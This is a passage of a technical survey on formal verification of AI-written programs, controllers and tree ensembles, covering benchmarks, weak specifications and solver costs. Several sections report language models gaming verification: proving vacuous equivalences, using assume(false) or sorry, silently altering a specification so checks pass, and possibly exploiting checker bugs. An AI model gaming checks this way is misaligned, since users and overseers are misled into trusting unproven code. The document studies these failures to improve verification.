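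The method verified 81 of 105 systems, some of them without a controller. The properties were safety, stability, staying within a set, and reaching the origin from a given region. Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five older tools, which together had verified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle. Only 11 of these results satisfied the exact conditions. Some of the others had depended on numerical tolerances like those that affect the Duffing example.

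Solvers alone often cannot confirm certificates for systems with non-polynomial equations. Of the 81 certificates that the full method verified, solvers alone could confirm all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40. The method mainly covers systems without random disturbances, and almost all the systems are defined by equations from research papers rather than by measurements of a particular machine.

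Language models can write controllers that nobody could read. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models write the weights of small neural networks directly. The verifier Storm then calculated the exact probability that each network meets its requirement, given a model of the environment that specifies the probability of every outcome. In all 18 runs, across three environments, the first version achieved the highest possible probability.

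Work closer to industry has weaker proofs. Programmable logic controllers run much of the equipment in factories, and language models can write programs for them too. But *SemaPLC* (2026) notes that formal verification works only for the kinds of program the verifier supports. *PLCWorld* (2026) argues for testing the programs against a simulated plant, because a controller's outputs move machines and workpieces, whose new positions limit what the controller can do next.

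In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 174 Python controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill. An automatic audit combining solver proofs with code analysis and random tests established key safety properties for all 174. Neither these properties nor the score that guided the search revealed a stall, and Siboni and colleagues conclude that a specification must also require progress.

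A program can satisfy the trolley's safety property without moving the trolley toward the centre. One that always returns $a = 0$ leaves the trolley wherever it started, yet the set from −1.5 to 1.5 satisfies all three conditions for an invariant. Requiring the distance from the centre to shrink by at least a tenth at each step would rule out that program but still allow $a = -0.5x$.

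## Programs and proofs written by language models

The trolley that never moves satisfies its safety property but is useless. Ordinary software can fail in the same way, and language models now write it together with formal proofs. These programs contain loops and accept inputs of any size, so Rice's theorem applies, and whoever writes the program has to supply part of the proof.

### A proof about the largest number in a list

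Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The following Dafny program should return the largest number in a list `a`:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
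    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which limits the inputs to lists with at least one element. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which the result must satisfy. Here `m` must be at least as large as every element. Together the two lines form the specification. The rest of the program goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in `m`.

The lines marked "invariant" are there for the verifier. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop, and it works like the inductive invariant that kept the trolley within its limits. The important one here is that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` elements. Dafny uses the solver Z3 to settle three questions:

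1. Is the invariant true before the first pass? Yes, because `i` is 1 and `m` is the first element.
2. If it is true before a pass, is it still true afterwards? Yes, because the pass raises `m` if the next element is larger.
3. When the loop ends, does the invariant imply the postcondition? Yes, because `i` then equals the length of the list.

None of these questions is about a particular list, so the proof covers lists of every length. Dafny also proves that the loop ends and that the program never reads past the end of the list.

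Now suppose someone adds the line `m := m + 1000` after the loop. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 1,007. Dafny still accepts it, because 1,007 is at least as large as every element. The specification lacks a clause that requires the result to come from the list:

```
ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |a| && a[k] == m
```

Only one number can satisfy both clauses. If two did, each would be in the list and at least as large as the other, so they would be equal. Dafny now rejects the program with the extra line. It also rejects the original, correct program until someone adds another invariant, that `m` is one of the first `i` elements.

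Verus checks Rust programs in much the same way. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts Dafny and Verus with Lean, in which the author writes the proof as a sequence of commands instead of leaving most of it to an SMT solver. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Relying on a Lean proof means trusting this kernel, which is much smaller than Z3 and the translation into formulas that a Dafny proof depends on. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) add in *VERINA* that Lean shows the intermediate steps of a proof, which helps a language model see where a failed attempt went wrong.

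### How often language models succeed

Researchers ask language models to write code and a proof from a formal specification, to write only the specification from a plain-language description, or to write the specification, code and proof from such a description.

The first task has become much easier for the models within a year. Thakur, Lee and colleagues wrote Lean specifications by hand for 161 short programming exercises (*CLEVER*, 2025). Sosso, Arora and Spitters gave these specifications to three language models that could run Lean, read its error messages and search its libraries (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026). GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 105 of the exercises, Claude Opus 4.6 for 104, and Kimi K2.5 for 77.

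*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of September 2025, nine older models had together solved only 13 of the 161 exercises. Those models had five attempts at each exercise and few tools, so the newer models' success is partly due to better test conditions. The exercises also come from a well-known set published in 2021, and solutions to them may have been in the models' training data.

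Bursuc and colleagues also compared languages, with more than 2,000 tasks in each:

| Language | Best single model (September 2025) | Its success rate | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Verus may be harder for the models than Dafny because its programs use machine integers, which can overflow, and the models' training in Lean may have been mostly on mathematics. Adding a plain-language description to the formal specification made no significant difference. On the narrower task of restoring missing hints, such as loop invariants, to existing Dafny programs, the success rate of the best single model rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that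 this task doesn't test whether a model can repair a specification.

Writing specifications is harder to score, because no program can check what a person meant. Ye and colleagues use proofs where possible, and tests otherwise, to compare each generated specification with one that people wrote and checked. One of their exercises is to remove the element at position `k` from a list, counting from 0, so `k` must be less than the list's length. Requiring `k` to be less than the length minus 1 would wrongly exclude the last element, while allowing `k` to equal the length would include a position that doesn't exist.

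CLEVER is stricter. It counts a specification only if the model also proves it equivalent to the hidden one that people wrote. The third benchmark, *VeriContest* (2026), has 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The table gives the best results on all three, starting with the newest:

| Date | Benchmark | Language | Model | Correct specification | Specification, code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
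| 2026 | CLEVER | Lean | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 36.6% |
| May 2026 | VeriContest | Verus | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 6.8% |
| May 2025 | VERINA | Lean | o3 | 52.3% | 3.2% |
| May 2025 | CLEVER | Lean | best of several | 1.9% | 0.6% |

The two results from 2026 differ so much partly because competition problems are harder than short exercises. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of the VeriContest problems but completed only 13.8 per cent of the proofs. Feedback also affects the results. In 2025, Ye and colleagues measured a best proof rate of 11.2 per cent for a single attempt, from a model specialized in proofs. The best rate rose to 20.1 per cent when models could revise their proofs up to 64 times in response to Lean's error messages.

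The figures for specifications may be too high where they depend on tests. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the VERINA problems more demanding tests and reported that the scores of eight models fell sharply, for code as well as specifications.

In practice, the model would work from its own specification, with no hidden one to compare it with. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) notes that an error or an unusual choice in that specification can make the rest of the work easier or harder, and can even change its goal. Good scores on the separate tasks therefore don't guarantee a good overall result.

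Sosso and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 write its own specification, a program and a proof that the two agree, and it succeeded on 151 of 157 exercises. They counted a specification as valid if a fresh copy of the same model judged it a reasonable reading of the description. They inspected these judgements and found them reliable, but the 96 per cent success rate still depends on them, because Lean checked only the proofs that the programs met their specifications.

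### Proofs that establish too little

The program that adds 1,000 to the maximum has a weak postcondition, which is probably the most familiar reason a correct proof can be nearly useless. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) gives two more examples. Dafny accepts an absolute-value function that always returns 0 if the postcondition only requires a nonnegative number, and a sorting function that always returns an empty list if the postcondition only requires a sorted list. The sorting postcondition should also require the result to contain the same elements as the input.

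Weak specifications are common in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of problems. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that a language model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the inspected successes, the model had proved something other than what the original problem required.

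A program may also have no postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on the exercises that CLEVER also draws on. Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, or 99.1 per cent. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had mostly proved that they finish and don't crash. At least 355 of the accepted programs, or 22 per cent, failed a demanding set of tests.

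The examples in the original prompt had no postconditions either, and the model imitated them, so this result doesn't show what Claude could do if told to write a full specification. Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. That figure is a poor estimate of how many proofs were meaningful, because a postcondition can be complete without referring to a separate specification. For example, the second clause for the maximum doesn't refer to one.

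Their own system requires such a reference in every component, but it still produced many faulty programs with complete proofs. In one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) failed hidden tests, and in another, 229 of 1,545 did (14.8 per cent). Errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests may account for some of these failures.

For the second set, a tool also checked the specifications more directly, by turning each postcondition into a small program and testing whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed their tests, only 535 (41 per cent) had specifications that passed this check and a similar one for preconditions. Most of the proofs therefore did not establish that the code was right, although it apparently was.

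Contradictory requirements have a more drastic effect, because they make Dafny accept any program. Suppose the precondition for the maximum function requires the list to have more than 0 elements and fewer than 1. No list meets both conditions, so there is no permitted input for which the result could be wrong. Other verified code could expose the mistake, because it would have to prove the precondition before calling the function, but unverified code could call it without that check.

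Sosso and colleagues found a related gap in CLEVER's scoring. To show that two specifications are equivalent, a model must prove that every program satisfies both or neither. Two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore count as equivalent, even if one requires a number that is both odd and even and the other requires a number greater than itself. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

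A model can also weaken a proof by adding assumptions. In Dafny and Verus, `assume(false)` makes the verifier accept a false statement as true, which lets it prove anything. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues search each answer for such tricks before scoring it. They also prevent the model from editing the specification, since it could otherwise replace the postcondition with "true". These checks are easy to automate because they match a few known patterns.

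A change to the specification is harder to catch when there is a good reason for it. Vojdani retells a case from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula. A user wanted a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three, starting 0, 0, 1, but mistakenly typed n − 4 instead of n − 3 in the last term. The fourth number then depended on one before the start of the sequence, so the specification failed. The language model fixed this by declaring the fourth number to be 1. Everything then passed, but the sequence ran 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 rather than the intended 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4. The system exposed the change only because it also translated the Dafny text back into plain language for the user.

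### Faults in the benchmark's own specifications

People make these mistakes too. The CLEVER team tried to avoid loopholes, spending an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it, but Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161. The language models first detected most of these faults while trying to prove equivalence, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier automated test had flagged only 18 specifications.

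Forty-eight of the 80 faults were slips in expressing an idea in Lean. In 15 cases the author had written "and" where "if ... then" was needed. In a specification for finding the maximum m of a list, the right clause is "if k is a position in the list, then element k is at most m". The faulty clause, "k is a position in the list, and element k is at most m", requires every number k to be a position in the list, so no program can satisfy it. In another 21 specifications, the author had misread the plain-language description.

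Nobody can complete a proof against an impossible specification, so the error gets noticed. If a specification is too weak or slightly wrong, a proof can still succeed and the error may go unnoticed. Claude proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's specifications, but for 34 of them, about a third, the specification was faulty.

Specifications can also fail by being too close to the code. Thakur and colleagues describe a function that must return "true" exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. If the specification states this as a formula that a computer can evaluate, a language model can copy it into the program, and the proof is trivial. If the formula contains a mistake, so will the program, and the proof can't reveal it. Thakur and colleagues therefore wrote CLEVER's specifications in a form that a computer can't simply evaluate.

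The benchmark leaves out MD5, a procedure that computes a short fingerprint of a file. MD5 is defined only by the steps that produce the fingerprint, so a specification would have to repeat the program almost line by line. For such a function, a person gains very little by reading the specification instead of the code.

### The case for code that nobody reads

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann makes the most direct argument that proofs can replace reading generated code. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. For example, the proof of the small operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. Language models are becoming good at writing proofs, and Kleppmann expects them to do so without expert guidance within a few years. They may invent nonsense, but this does little harm because the proof checker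 rejects a bad proof and the model tries again.

Generated code also increases the need for proofs, since otherwise people have to review it. Kleppmann would rather have a proof than a review, and concludes that people could then stop looking at the code, "just like we don't bother looking at the machine code generated by a compiler". He accepts that somebody still has to check that the proved properties are the ones that matter. But he considers writing a specification far easier than writing a proof by hand, and thinks language models could help by translating between formal and plain language. He considers the risk of losing some meaning in translation manageable.

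Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering* (published in *Communications of the ACM* in June 2026), proposes a similar remedy but starts from a less optimistic view. Meyer sees two obstacles to programming by prompt. The first is that language models produce plausible text, while a program is useful only if it is correct or very nearly so. Formal verification deals with this obstacle. The second is that people find it hard to say what they want. Meyer regards writing prompts as a form of requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system should do, and calls that one of the toughest disciplines in software engineering.

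Formal specification makes a requirement precise, but someone still has to decide what to require. Kleppmann and Meyer therefore disagree mostly about how much work remains once proofs are easy to produce. The CLEVER results partly support both. Each specification took forty minutes, which is quick compared with a long proof by hand, as Kleppmann expects, but half of the specifications were wrong.

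The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it looks. A programmer who doesn't read machine code has usually written or read the source code, which determines what the program should return for every input. A specification often allows several results for the same input, and the person who wrote it may not have noticed. For example, the first specification of the maximum allows infinitely many answers for every list.

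### Software without an agreed specification

Much software has no complete specification, and people may not agree on one. They can disagree even about short exercises. Besides the 80 faulty specifications, Sosso and colleagues found 13 exercises whose descriptions have another defensible reading. The most common disagreement was over how to handle inputs at the edge of the permitted range, such as what a function should return for an empty list.

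They then asked Claude to write down every admissible reading of 105 exercises. It produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 provably matched the hidden ones. Faults in the hidden specifications caused many of the failures, but among the 80 exercises with sound ones, the extra readings raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65. An accounting system or a game involves thousands of decisions like these, and programmers often discover that a decision is needed only when they write the code for it. If a language model writes the code and nobody reads it, the model makes those decisions, and a proof against an incomplete specification won't reveal them.

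Sometimes people agree on what a program should do but can't prove that it does it. One CLEVER exercise asks for the nth Fibonacci number that is also prime. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such numbers, so nobody can prove that the program will find one for every n. The program still works for any n that people are likely to try, and requiring a proof would mean rejecting a useful program.

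These objections are weaker for software with short requirements that most people would accept, and Kleppmann's argument is strongest there. Examples include a sorting function, a file compressor and access control that prevents customers from reading each other's data.

### Time, memory and the machine underneath

Dafny proves that the maximum program finishes, but not how soon. A program that compares every element with every other element also finds the maximum and could satisfy the same specification. For a list of a million numbers, it makes about a trillion comparisons instead of a million. The specification doesn't limit memory use either. Verification tools can prove limits on running time if someone writes them down, but a function's specification usually covers only its inputs and result.

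Security can depend on behaviour that the specification omits. Suppose a function must return "true" exactly when a typed password matches the stored one. A natural program compares the two letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It satisfies the specification, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right. An attacker who can measure this leak, which engineers call a side channel, can guess the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion. A reader with experience in security would probably recognise the pattern in the code, but couldn't find it in the postcondition, which covers only the return value.

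Integers in a proof may also behave differently from those in the running program. Vojdani proved in Dafny that an absolute-value function never returns a negative number. The same function in Java returns −2,147,483,648 unchanged, because Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647. Dafny's integers have no limit, so the proof is correct but doesn't cover this case. A comparison of the two versions on 1,000 test inputs found the discrepancy.

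AWS used the same combination for its policy language Cedar, according to Vojdani. Engineers proved properties of a simple version and compared it with the production code on millions of generated inputs. They found 4 bugs through the proofs and 21 more through the tests. Similarly, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof of a file compressor had assumed that this software worked correctly.

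Proof checkers can have bugs too, although Kleppmann writes that they are so small and so well verified that sneaking a false proof past one is virtually impossible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a short, bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

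A bug in the proof checker matters more when a language model writes the proofs. A person who finds a shortcut that exploits the bug will probably wonder why it works, but a system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may use the shortcut without anyone noticing. Running a second, independently written checker on the finished proof would catch this unless both checkers had the same fault, and it would take far less effort than reading the code.

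## How the cost of a proof grows with the size of the model

Finding a proof or a counterexample can take from milliseconds to days, and the time doesn't depend only on the number of leaves. Kumar's solver needed less than a second to find a violation of the groundwater rule in an ensemble with 2,380 leaves. In *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019) needed 20 hours to prove an upper limit on predicted house prices for an ensemble with at most 2,560 leaves.

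### From one tree to many

Single trees are easy to verify, because the smallest change that flips a prediction is the one that moves the input to the nearest leaf with a different label. Chen and colleagues showed that one pass through the tree finds that leaf, so a tree with a million nodes takes about ten times as long as one with 100,000.

Ensembles are harder because their output depends on a combination of leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete even to decide whether any input at all gets a positive score. Their proof translates a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about trees. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. The translation works as follows:

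1. Create one feature for each letter. A value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Create one tree for each clause, which tests the clause's three letters.
3. Exactly one path through each tree makes its clause false. Give the leaf at the end of that path a value of minus the number of clauses, and give every other leaf a value of 1.

With three clauses, an input that makes them all true scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If one clause is false, the score is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and each further false clause lowers it more. Some input gets a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ensemble would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such program can exist.

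Each of these trees has three tests, so a person could read any of them in seconds, but after reading them all, the person still wouldn't know whether a positive score is possible. The problem is therefore hard for people as well as solvers. But real ensembles come from training data, not from 3-SAT problems, and they are often much easier to verify than the worst case.

### Why few features help

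Chen and colleagues also found a more precise limit. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, the time for an exact answer grows no faster than

$$\min\{\,n^K,\ (2Kn)^d\,\}$$

The first expression counts the ways to pick one leaf from every tree. The second limits how many of those combinations an input can actually reach, given that every leaf is a box in $d$ dimensions. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and four features, they come to

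$$32^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{150} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6400^4 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{15}$$

No computer could check the first number of combinations. A program that checked a billion per second would finish the second in 19 days, but even that overestimates the time needed. The 100 trees contain 3,100 tests. If these are spread evenly over the four features, they divide the space into 776⁴ boxes, or about 363 billion, which the same program could check in about six minutes.

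With few features, additional trees only add lines to the same grid. Doubling the number of trees squares the first expression but multiplies the second by only 16. Each additional feature, however, multiplies the second expression by 6,400. With 40 or more features, the second expression is larger than the first and no longer helps, as is the case for a digit model with 784 pixels.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani observed this difference with their tool VoTE, which can list every combination of leaves that some input reaches. On a vehicle-collision problem with six features, it could check ensembles of 20 to 25 trees. On the digits, they stopped it after 72 hours on an ensemble of five trees. Trees trained on so many pixels seldom test the same one, so the leaves in a combination seldom contradict each other and VoTE can skip few combinations. Five trees of depth 10 have up to 10¹⁵ combinations.

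Yet VoTE also checked an ensemble of 300 boosted trees on the same digits. It took 26 minutes to determine, for all of about 10,500 test images, whether changing the brightness by one level anywhere within a window of 5 × 5 pixels could alter the prediction. Because only 25 pixels could vary at a time, most of the leaves were unreachable. Narrowing the question affected the running time far more than the 60-fold increase in trees did.

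### Properties that compare several inputs

The computation a proof requires also depends on how many inputs the property compares. A limit on the output concerns one input at a time, so the formula needs one copy of the model. Robustness around a given example also needs only one copy, because the example is fixed. Monotonicity and sensitivity each compare two inputs, so they need two copies. Sensitivity is whether changing only certain chosen features, by any amount, can flip the decision.

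Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a fault that takes three copies. Imagine a model for university admissions that rejects a student with a grade of 8.6, accepts one with 8.65 and rejects one with 8.7, although the three are otherwise identical. In general, a glitch consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$, with $x$ in the middle. The output at $x$ must be either higher than both of the others or lower than both, and the jumps must be large for the distance covered:

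$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{x^+_i - x^-_i} \ge \alpha$$

The user chooses $\alpha$, and a higher value selects glitches that are more abrupt. Models that are monotone in a feature can't have glitches in that feature.

Chandra and colleagues introduced this definition because checks for robustness and monotonicity can both flag reasonable behaviour. If a university has a cut-off grade, two nearly identical students on either side of it should get different answers. For one published model, a robustness checker found violations near 258 of about 2,200 test points. In 35 cases the nearby training examples also had different labels, so the model was probably right to change its prediction. In 137 cases the nearby examples all had the same label, and in the other 86 there were too few to tell. Glitches are more suspicious, as in a breast-cancer model whose predicted risk dropped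 and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased very slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this made no medical sense.

For the ensemble above, with 776 intervals on each of four features, we can count how many cases each kind of property involves if the inputs may differ in only one chosen feature:

| Inputs compared | Example | Cases to consider |
|---|---|---|
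| 1 | The output never exceeds a limit | 363 billion |
| 2 | Raising the feature never lowers the output | 141 trillion |
| 3 | The feature has no glitches | 36 quadrillion |

Each additional input multiplies the number of cases by a few hundred. If two inputs could differ in every feature, the count would be the square of 363 billion. Solvers skip most of these cases, so the counts don't predict actual times well, but they may help explain why Kumar's direct proof of monotonicity took 480 seconds.

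Chandra and colleagues proved that detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, the same complexity class as checking robustness. They report that their tool Vikriti can handle most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, with depths up to 8 and hundreds of features, in about an hour and a half. The sensitivity framework that Kumar lists reaches 800 trees, although it compares only two inputs. Glitches may be no harder to analyse partly because Vikriti found them in almost every published model it examined, so it may seldom have had to prove that there were none.

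### One violation or all of them

A single counterexample may not be enough. Sato and colleagues wanted a filter that would catch every input on which a model breaks a rule and send those inputs to other software. Their model predicts house prices from seven features, using 100 boosted trees of depth 3. One rule was that the predicted price must exceed 50,000, and the solver Z3 found houses for which it did not.

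To map all the violations, the method starts from one counterexample and grows a box around it. It extends the box in one direction at a time, as long as the solver finds another violation in the next strip. Once the box stops growing, the method excludes it and looks for violations elsewhere. Mapping the violations of this rule took 1,097 calls to the solver and 12 minutes. It took 23.5 hours with 180 trees and exceeded the 24-hour limit with 190 or more.

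Wider strips reduced the number of calls enough for the method to finish on ensembles of up to 220 trees. The boxes also contained more harmless inputs, and at 130 trees their total volume was about three times as large. A filter built from them would still catch every violation but would divert many more ordinary houses to the other software.

Counting violations, as XCount does, is also harder than finding one, because a count has to include every violating pair of inputs, while a search can stop at the first.

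### Trees, depth and features

Another of Sato and colleagues' rules, that the price must stay below 10 million, was true of the model. It therefore took only one call to the solver, which makes it a cleaner measure of how proof time grows:

| Trees of depth 3 | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 s |
| 150 | 1.3 s |
| 170 | 11.6 s |
| 200 | 11 min |
| 250 | 1.9 h |
| 300 | 14.5 h |
| 320 | 20 h |
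| 330 | more than 24 h |

Increasing the ensemble from 150 to 200 trees multiplied the proof time by 500. Sato and colleagues think such effects can't be predicted because the solver's internal shortcuts are too opaque. One possible explanation is that, in small ensembles, the highest leaves of all the trees add up to less than 10 million, which proves the rule immediately. Once that sum passes 10 million, the solver has to show that no house can reach all those leaves together.

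With 100 trees, increasing the depth from 5 to 10 raised the proof time from 15 seconds to 76 minutes, and at depth 14 the proof took 15.4 hours. The work outside the solver, which includes writing out the formula, took 84 seconds for the depth-14 model and less than one second for the 320 shallow trees. The deep model's formula was therefore probably much longer, but the solver finished it sooner than the formula for the shallow trees.

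Sato and colleagues found only a weak link between time and the number of features. When they went from 13 features to 14, the time to map violations of a rule about large houses dropped from 9.5 hours to 7.5 minutes. But each model has different violations, and the time depends heavily on how many there are and where they lie. Some of the models satisfied the rule that prices must exceed 50,000, so a single call proved it. Those proofs took 0.7 seconds with two features, 25 seconds with five and almost three hours with 15, which agrees better with the theory. The 10-million rule took less than a second with any number of features, presumably because it was easy to prove.

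Training data also affect verification time. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained two random forests for the collision problem with the same settings, 25 trees and a maximum depth of 20. VoTE checked the robustness of the first in 42 minutes. The second, which was also trained on copies of the data with random noise added, took almost 15 hours. The noise had produced longer branches, so VoTE had more combinations to explore.

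At each split, VoTE first explores the side that contains fewer inputs, because impossible combinations tend to show up there sooner. On the digit models, this made VoTE 3 to 12 times faster than always exploring the left side first or always the right.

### Stopping early

A user who can't wait for an exact answer may be able to use a bound instead. Veritas, the search tool by Devos and colleagues, can return both an upper and a lower bound on the model's highest output whenever the user stops it. Suppose the output must never exceed 5. An upper bound of 4.8 proves this, and an input that produces 5.2 refutes it. But if the upper bound is 5.6 and the highest output found so far is 4.7, the user still doesn't know whether the output can exceed 5.

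Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on 2,160 random questions for each of four datasets, with ensembles of 25 to 500 trees and a limit of 30 seconds per question. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as Chen and colleagues' merging method. When Veritas didn't find it, the gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95 per cent of cases for three of the datasets and in 69 per cent for HIGGS. The merging method's gap was that small in 3 to 11 per cent of cases for those three datasets.

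With a gap of that size, an upper bound of 6 means the true maximum could be anywhere from 3 to 6. This proves that the output never exceeds 10 but doesn't show whether it can exceed 5. The time a proof takes therefore depends partly on the margin by which the model satisfies the property, which nobody knows before the check.

Devos and colleagues also point out that robustness is comparatively easy to check, because only leaves near the given example matter. Finding the highest output over all possible inputs is the hardest problem of this kind, because no leaves can be ruled out in advance. A global guarantee therefore usually takes more computing time than a local one.

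### Training models that are easy to verify

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) change the model instead of the verifier. Their ensembles decide by majority vote. If an attacker can change each feature by at most $k$, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than $2k$ apart. The researchers call such ensembles "large-spread".

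This prevents cases like their example of an ordinary ensemble, in which three trees test the same feature. The feature has the value 11, and the attacker can change it by 2. The first tree votes wrongly if the value falls to 10 or below, and the second if it rises above 12. The attacker can't change the third tree's vote. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees, but not both at once, so the majority stays correct. A verifier has to examine the trees together to discover this, which makes the problem hard when there are many trees and features.

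If the first two thresholds were 10 and 15, no value could be within 2 of both. In a large-spread ensemble, changing a feature can therefore affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees use different features, so they never conflict, and the verifier can examine each tree separately:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote wrongly.
2. Sort these changes by size.
3. Combine just enough of the smallest ones to fool a majority, and check whether the result is within the attacker's limit.

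If the limit applies to each feature separately, the last step only requires counting the trees the attacker can fool. If the limit is on how many features change, the sizes of the changes needed to fool each tree add up. For $N$ nodes and $m$ trees, the check takes on the order of $N + m \log m$ steps, or roughly 7,000 for 101 trees with 32 leaves each.

Some of the difficulty moves to training. Calzavara and colleagues proved that picking a large-spread ensemble of a given size out of an existing forest is NP-hard. In their tests, any two trees from an ordinary forest broke the large-spread condition, because the most useful features appeared in many trees with the same thresholds. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs, repeatedly adds the one with the fewest conflicts, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. This can fail, especially for large ensembles, but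 dividing the features among several groups of trees makes it more likely to succeed.

On four public datasets, including handwritten digits and web spam, verification took seconds. The ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones, and Calzavara and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs as acceptable. Some loss is to be expected, because the algorithm moves thresholds away from the values fitted to the training data.

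The method also needs many features. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 0.05, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten trees can test any one feature. A model with only the four earthquake features could have at most 40 trees, and only if each tree tested a single feature. Large-spread training therefore suits models with many features, for which Chen and colleagues' limit is not useful. It also fixes the distance in advance, so a quick check of robustness to larger changes requires a new ensemble.

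Kumar's monotone constraints similarly allowed the solver to check one tree at a time. In both cases, the designer has to know before training which property will matter.

### The cases side by side

The times below come from different computers and different years, so only large differences mean much.

| Artifact | Size | Question | Time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access policies | mostly under 100 lines | Various, such as whether strangers have access | 0.16 s or less for 99% | exact, or "unknown" |
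| Earthquake trees | 2,380 leaves, 4 features | Does deep groundwater rule out spreading? | under 1 s | exact (violation) |
| Earthquake trees, constrained | 100 trees, 4 features | Does stronger shaking never lower the score? | 480 s | exact (proof) |
| Earthquake curves and surfaces | about 26,300 nodes, 4 features | Are distant sites under weak shaking safe? | 22 min | exact (violation) |
| Particle-physics trees (HIGGS) | 300 trees | What is the smallest change that flips a prediction? | 68 min per input | exact |
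| The same trees | 300 trees | The same | 1.29 s per input | lower bound |
| House-price trees, shallow | at most 2,560 leaves, 7 features | Is the price always below 10 million? | 20 h | exact (proof) |
| House-price trees, deep | 100 trees of depth 14, 7 features | The same | 15.4 h | exact (proof) |
| Pong controller, repaired | about 31 nodes | Does it never lose? | under 5 s | exact for the simplified game |
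| Drone controller | 177 nodes | Is it safe between control steps too? | under 7 min | proof from an overestimate of the drone's movements |
| Program for eight cars | 1 branch, 16 state variables | Do the cars stay safe forever? | 20 min, including writing the program | proof for the model of the cars |

The earthquake trees probably took much less time than the shallow house-price trees because the model has fewer features and the solver could stop as soon as it found a violation. For the controllers, most of the solver's work comes from modeling motion over time. The Pong tree is tiny, but the formula has to cover up to 40 steps. The program for the cars has a single branch, but the search for its invariant involves 16 state variables.

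Size predicts the difficulty of a proof even less well for ordinary programs. A program that searches for a prime Fibonacci number larger than its input takes only a few lines, but nobody has proved that it always finishes.

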